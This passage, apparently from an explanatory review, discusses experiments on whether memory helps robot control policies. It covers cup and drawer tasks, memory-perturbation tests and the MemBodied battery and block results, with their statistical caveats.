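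This comparison was an analysis after the fact, and its 90% interval runs from −4 to +4 points, so a small benefit remains possible. Memory might not help because a run counted as a success if the robot touched the correct cup, even after trying a wrong one. In a related test with the cups in view, the robot often succeeded by trying again within the same run. The first cup it tried was correct in only 88 of 177 successful runs with memory and 88 of 178 without it.

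Individual outcomes can also change without changing the success rate. If clearing a memory turns b successes into failures and c failures into successes over n runs, the success rate falls by (b − c)/n, but (b + c)/n of the outcomes change. Luo and colleagues measured both quantities in a second game, which required the robot to remember a colour. They altered what the robot had stored during its first attempt and compared 388 pairs of second attempts.

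| Change to the stored memory | Outcomes that changed |
|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0% |
| Smallest possible change to the stored numbers | 11.9% |
| Different record containing the same fact | 13.1% |
| Record containing a different fact | 14.2% |

A changed outcome was poor evidence that the robot had used the remembered colour, because a numerical change too small to carry useful information altered almost as many outcomes as a false fact. Across the two versions of the game, false facts changed on average 1.0 percentage point more outcomes than records with the same fact (90% interval −2.3 to +4.4). The procedure for inserting altered records may itself have affected the robot, because the exact copies did not go through it.

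This game was also a weak test of memory, because the second attempt showed the colour again and the robot's success rate was close to chance. The replacement records reached every decision unmodified in only 70% to 83% of runs, so some of the false facts may have had no chance to affect the robot.

Luo and colleagues therefore built ChainBench, in which the robot needs a fact from an earlier episode. It first sees which drawer belongs to an object. After several unrelated episodes, it faces two closed drawers whose appearance gives no clue to which is correct, and it may choose only once.

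| Memory, 202 tests | Correct drawer | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 39.1% |
| Shuffled records | 51.5% | 38.6% |
| Correct records | 100% | 74.3% |

In this test, shuffling the records removed the entire gain. With the records intact, the robot always chose the right drawer, and the remaining failures came from its movements. The test used a simple rule to read carefully prepared records, so it shows what correct information can achieve, not whether a robot would reliably store and find it. The benefit also depends on limiting the robot to one choice. If it could open a second drawer, one retry would be enough to find the right one without memory.

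### A failure the camera no longer shows

*MemBodied* (Pala, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) includes a simulated task in which trying again did not make up for a lack of memory. A robot had to insert two batteries and change their orientations until a meter showed that the combination was correct. After a failed test, the meter returned to rest, so the robot could not tell from the current image what it had already tried.

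The researchers compared a policy (the model that controls the robot) that had memory with one that saw only the current situation. The memory is a fixed-size internal state that records actions and their visible results, together with a compact representation of the first image. It lasts for one run, so the repeated battery tests are tries within a single attempt.

| Result in 50 runs | With memory | Without memory |
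|---|---|---|
| Inserted both batteries | 23 | 20 |
| Then found the correct orientation | 20 | 8 |

Among runs in which the robot inserted both batteries, the policy with memory succeeded in 87% and the stateless one in 40% (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple comparisons). The policy with memory usually needed at most one more try after a failure, while the stateless policy made a median of four. More tries help little when each starts from the same image and the policy tends to respond the same way.

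Pala and colleagues trained the two policies separately, and the memory added parameters to the model, so remembering the failure may not explain the whole difference between them. The groups of 23 and 20 runs are also small and exclude runs in which the robot dropped a battery.

Hidden information had the same effect in another task. The robot moved a block from one of four pads to the centre, pressed a button and then had to return the block to its original pad. Both policies completed the first two steps in every run. The stateless policy then chose the correct pad in 13 of 50 runs, about what guessing would achieve, while the policy with memory did so in 37.

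As with the silent radio channels, memory matters here because a later decision depends on information that the current observation doesn't contain. It matters less if the agent can easily recover that information, for instance by touching another cup. On robot tasks where the current images contained everything needed, the policy with memory scored 95.1% and a comparable policy without memory scored 94.2%. Most of the benefit appeared on longer tasks, where success rose from 85.2% to 90.6%.

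The remembered information also has to be about the current situation. When Pala and colleagues carried the memory state from one run into the next, average success on the five memory tasks fell from 50.0% to 36.8%, and success on the battery task fell from 40% to 24%. Old information may have misled the robot, but the policy had also learned to start each run with a fresh state, so an unfamiliar state could have disrupted it regardless of what that state contained.

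Remembering several failures proved harder than remembering one. In a task that required finding the right order of three coloured blocks, the policy with memory tested 35 of the 38 arrangements it completed, while the stateless policy tested 14 of 40. But after a test ruled out an arrangement, the policy with memory built and tested a new one in only 10 of 28 runs. Its errors in this longer search resembled the stateless policy's.
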